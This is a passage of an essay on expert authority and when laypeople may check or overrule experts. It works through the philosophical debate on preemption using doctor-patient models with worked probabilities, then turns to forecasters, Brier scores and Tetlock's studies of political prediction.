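# How outside tests and disputes over who is an expert weaken expert authority, from doctors to AI systems

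## What expert authority is and what it means to check it

A person, body or system has expert authority when others accept its word because it is better placed than they are to know about the subject. Patients rely on expert authority when they take a drug on a doctor's advice, and so do governments that follow their epidemiologists. Philosophers study it both in political philosophy, as part of the question of when anyone has a duty to obey, and in social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge. The usual reason for deferring to experts is that they are right more often than other people. That reason is circular unless there is a standard for being right other than the expert's own word, and anyone who can apply that standard can use it to check the expert.

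Suppose a driver's car will not start. A mechanic turns the key, hears only a click, tells her that the starter motor has failed, and fits a new one. She could not tell a starter motor from an alternator, but she can turn the key and see whether the engine starts.

### Being an authority and being in authority

An epistemic authority is a person, body or system that others have reason to believe because it is better placed to know. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, ties this authority to a subject, a time and the people for whom it holds. A mechanic is an authority for a driver on engines but not on her taxes, and he would stop being one on engines if she learned the trade herself. Nor is he an authority for an equally good mechanic. The difference in reliability must also be substantial. In Jäger's example, an adviser who is right 80% of the time is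 not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Jäger allows that instruments and theories can have authority too, though he thinks the authority of persons is arguably more basic, since people produce the instruments. The fault-code reader that a garage uses to check a car's electronics would count, and a computer program might too.

Expertise is a simpler notion than authority, which takes two parties. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, defines expertise as relative reliability, meaning that an expert judges a subject more reliably than others do, whether through greater knowledge, better methods or access to information that others lack. On this definition, the best mechanic in the country could be someone nobody has heard of. People can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority, as *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out. A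 mechanic does this when he treats another mechanic's diagnosis as one clue among several.

Practical authority, by contrast, is the power to give others a duty to act by directing them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this "normative power to impose duties" among the common ways of understanding political authority. The mechanic doesn't have this power, so when he tells the driver that her brakes are dangerous, she can still drive off. But if a government vehicle inspector fails the car on its brakes, the driver has a duty to keep it off the road. As Viehoff says of authority in general, such a duty can hold even when the directive was a mistake.

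The political theorist Richard Friedman drew a related contrast between being "an authority" and being "in authority". According to McMyler's *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014), a person is an authority when she has special access to facts that don't depend on what anyone decides, and is in authority when an agreed procedure has put her in a position to decide something that people would otherwise dispute. These are, more plainly, authority by expertise, which the mechanic has, and authority by office, which the inspector has.

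On McMyler's reading of Friedman, this distinction differs from the one between epistemic and practical authority. All epistemic authorities hold their authority by expertise, but a practical authority may hold hers by office, by expertise or by both. Viehoff distinguishes two roles that expertise can play in the mixed cases. It might be the reason why people have to obey someone, or it might only be a reason to appoint her to an office whose authority rests on something else, such as the need for coordination. For example, a town that wants good vehicle inspectors will hire people who know about brakes, but if it hires the wrong candidate by mistake, drivers still have to obey her.

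Errors damage an expert's authority more than an office-holder's. McMyler, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, observes that some office-holders make a course of action right by choosing it. If a group lets one person decide which side of the road everyone drives on, driving on the right becomes the thing to do once she picks it. An expert can't do this, since a mechanic's saying that the starter motor is broken doesn't make it broken. McMyler adds that many office-holders also have to get facts right. An arbitrator, for example, has to find out whether someone broke a contract, but even then the ruling binds the parties because they agreed to accept it. A driver who knows that a mechanic's diagnosis is wrong has no reason to believe it. An outside test therefore threatens authority based on expertise much more directly than authority based on office.

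Deference is believing or doing what another says because they say it. *Theoretical Anarchism* gives the example of a stranger with no authority over you who orders you to hand over your wallet. If you give it to him because you judge that he could really use the money, you have done what he said but have not obeyed him, since you made up your own mind. The same is true of belief. A driver who hears the engine catch and concludes that the repair worked agrees with the mechanic but is no longer deferring to him.

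The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a strong form of deference called preemption, in which an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons on a question instead of being weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes Raz's view that commands should "exclude and take the place of some" of a person's other reasons, and his later remark that expert advice works the same way for belief. Whether deference to an expert has to take this form is disputed.

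A person can defer completely to an expert and still use what she knows herself. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes complete deference as treating an adviser as a "guru", which roughly means believing what you expect the adviser would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Suppose a driver noticed a burning smell last week but forgot to tell her mechanic. To defer completely to him, she has to work out what he would have said if he had known about the smell, not just accept what he did say.

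### De George's independent criterion

The American philosopher Richard De George set two conditions for legitimate epistemic authority in an essay on its nature and function and in his book *The Nature and Limits of Authority* (1985). People must be able to get the knowledge without taking the authority's word for it, and there must be an independent criterion for testing the authority's claims.

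De George's argument begins with how the authority came to know. The mechanic told the driver that the starter motor failed. He may have heard this from a colleague, who heard it from an apprentice, but someone in the chain must have looked at the motor, because people who all took each other's word for it would have no knowledge to pass on. The mechanic's word also doesn't make the motor broken. If the driver thinks she has good grounds to believe him, she must also think that what he told her would be true even if he hadn't said it. De George concluded that epistemic authority is a substitute, in which one person's knowledge makes up for another's lack of it. It is dispensable in principle, since the driver could learn car repair, and it is always open to challenge.

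De George does not require the driver to be able to test the mechanic's claims, but it must be possible for others to learn enough to do so. He also asks that anyone who defers have some grasp of the subject, at least enough to recognise that the other person is better informed, in a passage that the theologian Schubert Ogden copied into a 1996 notebook entry, *According to De George, "in order to grant anyone epistemic authority"*. (Viehoff includes a similar requirement, the identifiability condition, in his case against rule by experts.) In the same passage, De George says that someone looking for moral guidance judges from her own experience who can guide her, because that person seems to know more than she does or seems to act better. She has no test like turning the key to see whether the car starts. Two people with different ideas of good conduct will therefore pick different guides,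 even though both have followed De George's advice.

The argument about the chain seems right, but even if somebody must have reached the knowledge directly, people outside the trade may not be able to tell whether he did. An experienced mechanic may hear a failing bearing that no customer could hear, and only another mechanic with as good an ear could check him on the spot. The customer can check him later, when the bearing seizes. In a field where outsiders never see such an outcome, there may still be a perfectly good criterion that only insiders can use.

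Where outsiders can use it, there is a tension. What justifies the mechanic's authority is that cars start after he has worked on them, and this is exactly what lets the driver judge him. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the point in terms of probability. Once you know whether the sprinkler is on, knowing whether it is night tells you nothing more about whether the pavement is slippery:

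P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

An expert's belief is a sign that good evidence exists somewhere, and someone who can examine that evidence directly has little use for the sign. Once a driver knows that the engine starts, the mechanic's assurance should barely change the probability that the repair worked.

When a car starts after a repair, its owner is almost, but not quite, the mechanic's equal in judging the work. She knows that the car starts, but she still has to take his word that the starter motor was at fault and that the new one will last the winter. He may have tightened a loose battery cable in passing and charged her for a motor.

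### Two claims, and two senses of "weak"

Two claims about authority by expertise seem to follow. The checking claim is that such authority is weak where the people subject to it can apply an external criterion, a standard of success they can use without relying on the expert's word. They can then second-guess him, which means overruling or discounting him based on their own judgement or check. If the check supports him, they believe its result, and his word adds nothing. The disagreement claim is that authority by expertise is weaker still where people disagree about who the authority is.

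Suppose half the town trusts one garage, half trusts another, and the garages give opposite advice. A driver has to choose which to defer to, though she can judge mechanics little better than she can judge engines. Each mechanic keeps his following, but neither can settle a question for the whole town. If the mechanics disagree widely, it may also be that none of them knows the answer. Some could still be experts on Viehoff's definition, since a mechanic needs little knowledge to be more reliable than a public that is guessing.

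The two claims are in tension. A good public test weakens a mechanic's authority by letting customers judge his work, but it also settles arguments about which mechanic to use, because customers can try both and see whose repairs work. Without the test, customers lose a way to second-guess mechanics and a way to agree on whom to trust. We can't tell from the definitions alone which effect is larger.

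"Weak" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people stop deferring, or that they lose good reason to defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* makes this distinction for governments, separating morally legitimate authority from authority in a descriptive sense. Jäger makes a similar one for experts. On some accounts, people only have to believe that the expert is far better placed than they are, on others he actually has to be, and a third option requires both. A charming mechanic who never fixes anything may keep loyal customers for years without giving them good reason to trust him, whereas people have good reason to defer to the hermit but don't.

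People can lack good reason to defer to an expert even when the expertise is real. A driver in a strange town who gets contradictory advice from two garages may have no good reason to defer to either, even though one of them is excellent. A survey in which drivers report ignoring their mechanics would show that they have stopped deferring, but finding out whether they were right to stop would require looking at how their cars ran afterwards.

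### Testing the answer and testing the source

Turning the key tests the answer, meaning whether this particular piece of advice is right. Often there is no such test, or none that anyone would want to run. Suppose the mechanic also says that the timing belt is worn and could snap within the year, wrecking the engine. If the driver replaces the belt, she will never learn whether the old one would have snapped, and if she keeps it, she may find out by losing the engine. She can still test the source by finding out how often he has been right before, and use that to decide whether to trust the advice she cannot check.

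Testing an expert depends on testing the expert's answers. A mechanic's record, for example, consists of the times customers turned the key and saw whether the car started. A driver defers to the mechanic when she leaves her car at the garage and checks his work when she collects it. The check comes too late to change that decision but in time for her next visit, so it can either expose his mistakes or build his authority. The doubtful step is trusting him on questions she can't test because he did well on those she can. A mechanic who gets cars started may well give good advice about replacing belts, but he also earns money from every belt he sells, and customers rarely catch him out when that advice is wrong.

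Some checks are easier to make. Jäger reports that, according to the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, laypeople can always use reasons from outside the field to reassess a supposed authority. Other authorities may disagree with him, he may have made a logical mistake, or what he says may have false implications for other topics. If a mechanic says that nobody has ever changed the belt and that he changed it himself last spring, a customer who knows nothing about belts can see the contradiction. Jäger gives an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a doctor with a good record one day tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. Such checks catch gross failures, but the driver can't use them to find out whether her belt is worn. How far laypeople can rely on them is still an open question. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) develops a theory of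 rationality that takes expert authority seriously without exempting it from scrutiny by laypeople.

A check must also be reliable enough to justify overruling an expert. Suppose that when a mechanic says a fault is gone, he is right nine times out of ten. The driver checks by listening for an odd noise, which gives the right verdict seven times out of ten whether or not the fault is gone. Her check indicates that the fault remains. If their errors are independent, the odds that the fault is gone drop from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1. The mechanic is still right with a probability of 79%, so she would be foolish to overrule him. If her check were instead right 99 times in 100, which is roughly how reliable turning the key is, the odds would be 9 × 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 11, and the probability that he is right would fall to about 8%. The break-even point is a check that is right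 nine times in ten, as he is. So the checking claim is most plausible for people whose check is more reliable than the expert's judgement, and a person can easily be wrong about whether hers is.

Cases of expert authority differ in who can test the expert's claims and in how far people agree on who the expert is. Some claims can be tested by anyone, some only by other experts, and some by no test that all sides accept. A driver can test a mechanic's repair by starting the car, and there is usually fairly little disagreement over who is a good mechanic. A citizen wondering which politician is wise has no agreed test and finds little agreement on the answer. A patient agrees with nearly everyone about who the doctor is, but she can test only some of what he tells her, often only after she has taken the pills.

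## The doctor and the patient: deferring when you can test the advice

A woman has had a dry cough for three weeks. Her doctor says it is the tail end of a virus and that she should keep taking the blood-pressure pills she started last month. She suspects the pills, whose leaflet lists a cough as a side effect, and she could test this by stopping them for a fortnight to see whether the cough clears up. She accepts that the doctor knows far more about coughs than she does, but she wants to know whether she may trust her own judgement over his in this case.

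### The case for always deferring

Raz imagined someone in her position who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does. She still makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's view some extra weight. Sometimes the extra weight changes her mind, and in those cases she does as well as the authority. In the others she keeps her own view and her higher rate of error. Raz concluded that she can match the authority's accuracy only by letting its judgement replace hers every time. Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the Track Record Argument and argues against it.

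Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea of preemption to belief in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) explains that I am justified in deferring to someone in this way by my own conscientious judgement that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what he believes than by working it out myself. I may instead judge that a belief I take from him is more likely to survive my own later reflection. The patient makes such a judgement about her doctor, so she should believe that she has a virus.

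She does not have to forget the leaflet. Zagzebski compares preemption to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these facts before braking.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, choosing green about 75% of the time. If they choose at random in that proportion, they are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A patient with a good doctor is in much the same position, because most of her guesses about when he is wrong will be mistaken.

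### What overruling costs

Raz gives no figures, so the model here is this report's own, with made-up numbers. The doctor answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pills are causing the cough, correctly 90% of the time and the patient 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. The doctor is right in 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%, of those disagreements.

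If the patient always defers to the doctor, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrules him in a random half of their disagreements, she is right 75% of the time, and if she overrules him in all of them, she is right 60% of the time, the same as on her own.

On these figures, the patient does worse when she overrules the doctor than Raz's account implies. He says that where she sticks to her own view, her rate of mistakes stays as it was. But she is right only one time in seven when the doctor disagrees with her, compared with 60% of the time overall, because most of their disagreements are cases she has got wrong.

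Real patients don't overrule their doctors at random. They do it when something seems to show that the doctor is mistaken, such as a cough that disappears when they stop taking the pills. Let p be the doctor's reliability, s the fraction of his errors that such a check flags, and f the fraction of his correct advice that it flags by mistake. If the patient overrules him whenever the check raises a flag, she corrects some of his errors and spoils some of his good advice:

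accuracy = p + (1 − p)s − pf

This is better than always deferring only if

f/s < (1 − p)/p

For a check that catches 80% of the doctor's errors, the false alarms have to stay below these limits:

| Doctor's reliability (p) | Highest tolerable rate of false alarms (f) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

The better the doctor, the more precise a check must be to justify overruling him, because he makes fewer errors and more of his good advice could be wrongly flagged. Suppose anyone can apply a check that catches 80% of errors and flags 2% of correct advice. If patients used it to overrule a doctor who is right 90% of the time, the share of them who end up with the right answer would rise to 96.2%. If the doctor were right 99% of the time, that share would fall to 97.8%.

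The cough test does badly by this standard. Suppose that if the pills are to blame, stopping them clears the cough within a fortnight 80% of the time. If 40% of viral coughs would also clear up in that fortnight, f/s is 0.5, far above the limit of 0.11 for a doctor who is right 90% of the time, and a patient who trusts the test over him will be right only 62% of the time. She would probably feel sure, having watched the cough go. She could improve the test by starting the pills again and blaming them only if the cough comes back. If that cuts the false alarms to 3% and still catches 70% of the doctor's errors, she will be right about 94% of the time. Both versions are riskier than turning a car key, because she has to stop following the advice to test it, and her blood pressure may rise in the meantime.

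A check can also justify overruling a doctor even if it misses nearly all his mistakes. A pharmacy computer might flag only absurdly high doses. If it catches 2% of the errors made by a doctor who is right 99% of the time, and raises a false alarm on one in every 10,000 correct prescriptions, then f/s is 0.005, about half the limit. The computer would hardly change how often patients get the right treatment, but the errors it catches are the ones that might kill them.

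The patient could ask a second doctor whenever she disagrees with the first, and then do what the second says. If the second doctor is also right 90% of the time, independently of the first, the patient will be right in 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.9 = 91.8% of cases, slightly more often than if she always deferred to the first. Her hunch is far too weak to justify overruling a doctor, but it is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. In practice the gain would be smaller, because doctors who trained on the same textbooks and look at the same scan tend to make the same mistakes.

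### "Except when I am certain"

Lackey objects that always following an authority isn't the best policy, even if all we care about is being right. She says a patient would do better to follow her doctor except when she is certain he is wrong. The exception could instead be when she knows he is wrong, or when what he says is highly doubtful.

In the model, the patient's certainty is another check with its own s and f. If she feels certain that the doctor is wrong in 20% of the cases where he is wrong and 5% of the cases where he is right, f/s is 0.25 and she should ignore the feeling. Augusto Hexsel, drawing on Thomas Grundmann, makes much the same reply without the numbers in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. He argues that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty that an expert is wrong often comes from not knowing the expert's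 field.

If the patient overrules the doctor only when she knows he is wrong, rather than whenever she is certain, she has no false alarms, and the policy must help. Hexsel replies that a layperson can seldom know that an expert is wrong, and that learning what the expert thinks would defeat most of her claims to know it. The policy is also hard to follow, because knowing that the doctor is wrong feels the same to the patient as being certain and mistaken. If she tries to overrule him only when she knows, she will end up overruling him whenever she is certain.

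I think Lackey is still right about a narrower point, that some people's certainty is a good check on expert advice. A nurse who has given a drug every day for twenty years will rarely be wrong when she is certain that a dose is ten times too high, and Raz's argument gives her no reason to keep quiet.

### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills

The best-known objection to preemption is Zagzebski's own case of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour (4,000 a day in Jäger's retelling). If the doctor's word replaces all your own reasons, it seems that you should take the pills.

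Zagzebski answers that you don't have to follow the doctor's directive, because you can stop regarding him as an authority. You trust your judgement that he is a good guide to your health less than your belief that nobody should take so many pills. But as long as you conscientiously think he is the better guide, his directive preempts your own decision.

Lackey, who rejects preemption, and Grundmann, who defends it in *Preemptive Authority*, agree that this answer fails. Lackey objects that comparing what the doctor says with what you already believe, and siding with whichever you trust more, is just weighing evidence. Grundmann objects that a preempted reason has no weight left, so it can't discredit an authority. He compares it to looking at red widgets and then learning that a red lamp is shining on them. Once you know about the lamp, their looking red is no evidence of their colour, however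 vivid the red. If the doctor's word has preempted your own medical opinions in the same way, you can't use them to conclude that he has lost his mind.

Grundmann's solution is that the doctor's word replaces only the patient's medical reasons. She can still use reasons from outside medicine, and those are often enough for her to reject bad advice. If doctors ever prescribed pills by the thousand, she would have heard of it, so she can infer that her doctor is alone in prescribing them that way. She can also reject a doctor's claim that she is not in pain, because she can tell better than he can.

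Grundmann admits that a patient sometimes lacks these grounds. If she lives in an isolated community and has no idea what other doctors prescribe, it could be rational for her to take the pills. Someone might object that she should ask more doctors first because her life is at stake, but he points out that this would apply equally to ordinary prescriptions.

The example is not very good, though. Grundmann treats 40,000 pills an hour as possibly more than a body can manage and 4,000 as possibly manageable, but 4,000 an hour is more than one a second, day and night. At half a gram each, they would weigh 48 kilograms a day. Even the isolated patient can rule that out without medical knowledge, since she knows she has to sleep. A more troubling case would be a doctor who absent-mindedly writes "daily" for a drug that people should take once a week, because one tablet a day doesn't look absurd.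 The patient's best protection is the leaflet, which Grundmann's view allows her to use because it contains other experts' views. If she has lost it, neither Grundmann's rules nor her own sense of the outrageous will help her.

Grundmann's other defence is that advice can sound outrageous and still be right. One of his examples is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Studies have found that about 85% of people stay put, though switching raises their chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, because it wins whenever the first guess was wrong. In medicine, some specialists treat a child's peanut allergy by feeding the child tiny amounts of peanut, which might reasonably horrify a parent who had never heard of it. If the parent feels outrage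 at treatments like that as well as at blunders, the outrage has a high f, and the parent needs a better reason to overrule a good specialist.

### The doctor who lies

Lackey has since raised a more serious case in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. One of her examples, as Hexsel reports it, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical standing to sexually assault thousands of patients over thirty years. When a patient objected, he could tell her that the procedure was standard practice. Whether it is standard is a medical question, so if his word preempts her own medical reasons, Lackey argues, she must believe him.

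Hexsel replies that a patient has to defer only to what the doctor really believes, and this doctor does not believe what he is saying. If the assault begins before he offers his excuse, she already has plenty of reason to think he is lying, and the question of deferring to him never arises. Hexsel separately discusses the case where the doctor describes the procedure as routine beforehand.

The reply protects the patient in the first situation, but only because her own experience still counts as evidence of whether the doctor is honest. That seems right, but it means the reply depends heavily on the distinction between medical and other reasons. "This doesn't seem like an examination" is partly a judgement about medicine and partly a judgement about the doctor, and a frightened patient facing a confident doctor is badly placed to separate them. On Lackey's view she doesn't have to, because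 everything she has noticed counts as evidence.

A related problem is whom people treat as authorities. Lackey points out that someone who grew up in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leaders are the best guides to the truth, and that by Zagzebski's standard this makes it rational to believe them. Jäger replies that if an authority must actually be better placed to know the truth, the cult leader has no authority. Jäger admits that this does not help people who have picked the wrong authority, so a patient who grew up with a faith healer will go on seeing the healer.

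### Weighing the doctor's word

Lackey defends an alternative, the total evidence view, on which the patient should treat the doctor's opinion as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. Lackey thinks this is always the right way to treat experts. Others, including Jäger, think preemption is sometimes appropriate, for example when the patient knows nothing about the matter and the doctor is known to be highly reliable.

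The track record argument can't settle whether a patient should preempt, that is, set her own evidence aside and defer to the doctor. As Lackey observes, a patient could instead weigh all her evidence and count the doctor's word so heavily that it always outweighs the rest. She would then take the same pills as a patient who preempts, and be right just as often.

Grundmann's argument for deferring doesn't depend on track records. A good doctor has normally considered the patient's evidence and weighed it better than she could. If she adds her own reasons to his verdict, she will move at least slightly away from the judgement she considers better. She may also be counting the same evidence twice. Hexsel uses a version of this argument against Lackey's suggestion that the doctor's word could simply outweigh everything else. If the patient's own reasons have any weight, they must shift her confidence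 a little, even if they never change her mind.

A patient's own opinion should change her confidence in the doctor only if it reflects something he hasn't already considered. In the model it does, because their errors are independent. He is right 93% of the time when they agree and 86% when they disagree. A patient who ignores her own view will put the figure at 90% in both cases, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. But if he has already taken account of everything behind her opinion, he is right 90% of the time whether she agrees or not, and she should ignore her opinion. The two sides are largely making different assumptions about what the doctor has already considered.

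The difference between 86% and 90% rarely matters when the treatment is a packet of pills, but it can matter when the treatment is an operation. Suppose an operation is worth its risks only if the diagnosis has at least an 88% chance of being right. A patient who preempts will be 90% confident in the diagnosis and have the operation, while one who weighs her own doubts will be 86% confident and ask for another scan first.

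Grundmann's argument applies only if the patient has no reason to think that she has evidence the doctor lacks, that he is relying on something outside his field, or that the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. Suppose she hasn't told him that her cough eased over a weekend when she forgot to pack her pills. Both Grundmann and Lackey would let her use that fact, though the obvious thing to do is to tell him. If he listens and still says it is a virus, Grundmann would have her disregard the fact, while Lackey would let her continue to weigh it.

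Jäger thinks unshared evidence is common, since experts are not omniscient. He tells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. Jäger suggests the trainee had good reasons that the instructor didn't know about. Jäger may be right, but the instructor knew the route by heart, and I would have followed him too.

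Arnon Keren also defends preemption, with an argument about what trust is. As Jäger reports it, trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, and you haven't done that if you are still weighing your own reasons. So a patient who trusts her doctor must set her own reasons aside. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that the argument doesn't show it is rational to trust a doctor so completely. A patient who takes the pills but also reads the leaflet has partly lowered her guard, which seems a sensible way to treat most doctors.

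The two camps also disagree about whether an expert keeps his authority once a layperson can test what he says. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but you look up on a clear night and see nothing. You obviously needn't defer to him. Some preemptionists say this is because a question is no longer in the expert's domain when a layperson's method for answering it is at least as good as his. Jäger objects that, on this view, the astronomer would lose his authority even if you saw the comet, which "cannot be right".

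I think the checking claim is half right. Once you can see the comet, the astronomer's word adds nothing, but his success gives you more reason to believe him about the next one. Similarly, if the patient's cough clears up while she is still taking the pills, she no longer needs the doctor's word that they weren't causing it, and she has slightly more reason to trust him next time.

### Asking the doctor to explain

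The patient may want to understand her illness as well as know whether the doctor is right, and Jäger argues that preemption gets in the way. Understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together and how much each reason counts for or against a conclusion. A patient who has replaced all her reasons with "the doctor says so" can't do this. The objection is strongest when she and the doctor already agree, a case Jäger emphasizes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). She may have reached the right answer for good reasons, and preemption would require her to stop relying on them. Good teachers usually want their pupils to see where their own reasoning went right and where it went wrong, rather than set it aside.

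Grundmann replies that the patient can believe first and understand later. She accepts the diagnosis because the doctor gave it. She can then practise the medical reasoning without basing her belief on it, as a student works through problems with the answers at the back of the book. If her reasoning regularly leads to the doctor's conclusions, she has become an expert and can rely on it. Until then, she may ask as many questions as she likes, but the answers shouldn't change what she believes. Grundmann's 2026 book answers the ten most common objections to preemption and looks at how deferring to experts fits with thinking for oneself.

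Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers instead of authorities. Her model is the expert witness, who gives jurors evidence to weigh but doesn't tell them what verdict to reach. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. In Lackey's example, an oncologist called Matilda correctly tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but she hasn't seen the results and is relying only on a competent colleague's word. Lackey thinks Matilda knows that he has cancer but is in no position to tell him so as an expert, because she couldn't answer if he asked how she knew.

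*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* gives a different reason for asking a doctor how he reached his diagnosis. An expert's authority on a question depends on how well founded his belief about it is, but his expertise does not. A good doctor who has looked at the wrong patient's chart is still a good doctor, but he has no authority on this patient's cough. The patient may discover the mistake if she asks for his reasoning, but not if she only asks where he trained.

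Lackey adds that even when people can't tell which expert is more reliable, they can tell who explains clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. They can, and patients value these qualities, but a kind doctor who explains well can still be wrong more often than a rude one, and Lackey agrees that an adviser must also be reliable. Explanations help the patient judge the advice mainly when they give her something to check. If the doctor says it must be a virus because the cough began with a fever, she can remember whether she had one.

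She will still have trouble deciding what to do when her check flags his advice, because she doesn't know p, how often he is right. Suppose her check catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct advice. If she thinks her doctor is right 80% of the time, she will expect overruling him on every flag to raise her accuracy to 88%. But if he is actually right 95% of the time, overruling him on every flag will lower her accuracy to 89.5%. She could ask him how often he is right about coughs, but he probably doesn't know either, since most of the patients he was wrong about got better anyway and didn't come back to tell him.

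## Forecasters: what a published record does to authority

Unlike the doctor, a weather forecaster can easily find out how often she is right. If she says on Monday that there is a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, anyone can see on Tuesday whether it rained. After a year she has hundreds of forecasts to compare with what happened. A political commentator can go thirty years without anyone counting his hits and misses, and his predictions can't be scored if he only ever says that a war "might" break out.

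In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an online debate about expert prediction, the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock ranked weather forecasters with professional bridge players as some of the best judges of their own uncertainty. They attributed this to making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear, timely feedback. But they wrote that weather forecasts were less accurate three or four days ahead, and no better than a coin flip beyond a week.

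Someone planning a picnic for Tuesday can look up a forecaster's past record on Monday, but can't yet check whether the forecast for Tuesday is right. The published record leaves people just as dependent on the next forecast, which counts against the claim that outside checks weaken expert authority.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If she gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't show she was wrong, since about three such days in ten should be dry. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ann says 30% every day. Beth says 75% on four days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other six, which all stay dry. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Beth's forecasts help you decide which days to take an umbrella.

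The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better. Ann scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21, and Beth scores (3 × 0.25² + 1 × 0.75²)/10 = 0.075. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25.

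A forecaster graded by the Brier score, where lower is better, can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating. If she believes the chance of rain is 30% but announces q, her expected score is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest when q is 0.3. A commentator whose income depends on attention doesn't have this incentive to say what he thinks.

The score also depends on how hard the questions are. In a desert where it rains one day in fifty, a forecaster who says 2% every day will score about 0.02 knowing only the average. A fair comparison needs other forecasters who answer the same questions, or a simple rule as a baseline.

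### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock made this comparison for politics in a study that ran for almost twenty years, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and most of the questions concerned the next one, three or five years. According to Collins's notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible answers, and the expert divided ten points among them. One question was whether a country's growth would fall below 1.75%, land between 1.75% and 3.25%, or exceed 3.25%.

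According to Gardner and Tetlock's summary of the results in Cato Unbound, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Even in their own fields, experts struggled to forecast better than experts from other fields.

People who cite the study usually mention that Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The economist Bryan Caplan thought this comparison unfair to the experts. Collins reports Caplan's objection in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*: the questions were hard and the possible answers were all sensible, so random guessing could not produce absurd forecasts such as growth of a million per cent. Collins replies that the experts should be compared with the more-of-the-same rule, and they did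 poorly against that too. He seems right, since anyone can use the rule for free.

The economist John Cochrane offers a better defence in the same Cato Unbound debate. He says most economists spend their time on conditional questions, such as how much less people will work if a government raises their taxes. He compares asking the average economist about next quarter's unemployment to asking a tornado researcher whether it will rain at the weekend. This may well explain some of the poor results. But conditional forecasts are much harder to score, because a government either raises the tax or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Cochrane's defence therefore bases economists' claim to expertise on answers the public can't easily check.

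Tetlock sorted the experts using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many little things. The hedgehogs applied one idea everywhere, were unusually confident, and did worse than chance. The foxes drew on many sources, often said "however", and beat chance and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much. The experts with the biggest media profiles did especially badly. In the book's first chapter, Tetlock suggests this is because the media like pundits with the tenacity to win ideological fights, and such people tend to lack the habits that go with good forecasting. Viewers who assume the most familiar pundit is the best expert will therefore tend to choose badly.

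When their forecasts failed, the experts had ways to explain the failure. Tetlock and colleagues describe experts arguing that the predicted event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Tetlock's chapter cites supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, who had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up, or that Iraqi officials had moved them to Syria. Others said it had been prudent to overestimate the danger.

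Such excuses are sometimes true, and accepting them can change which forecasters score better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and vanished if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers acknowledge that the study was small and its measure of expertise crude, but it does count against the view that experts know nothing about the distant future.

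### Did the experts lose standing?

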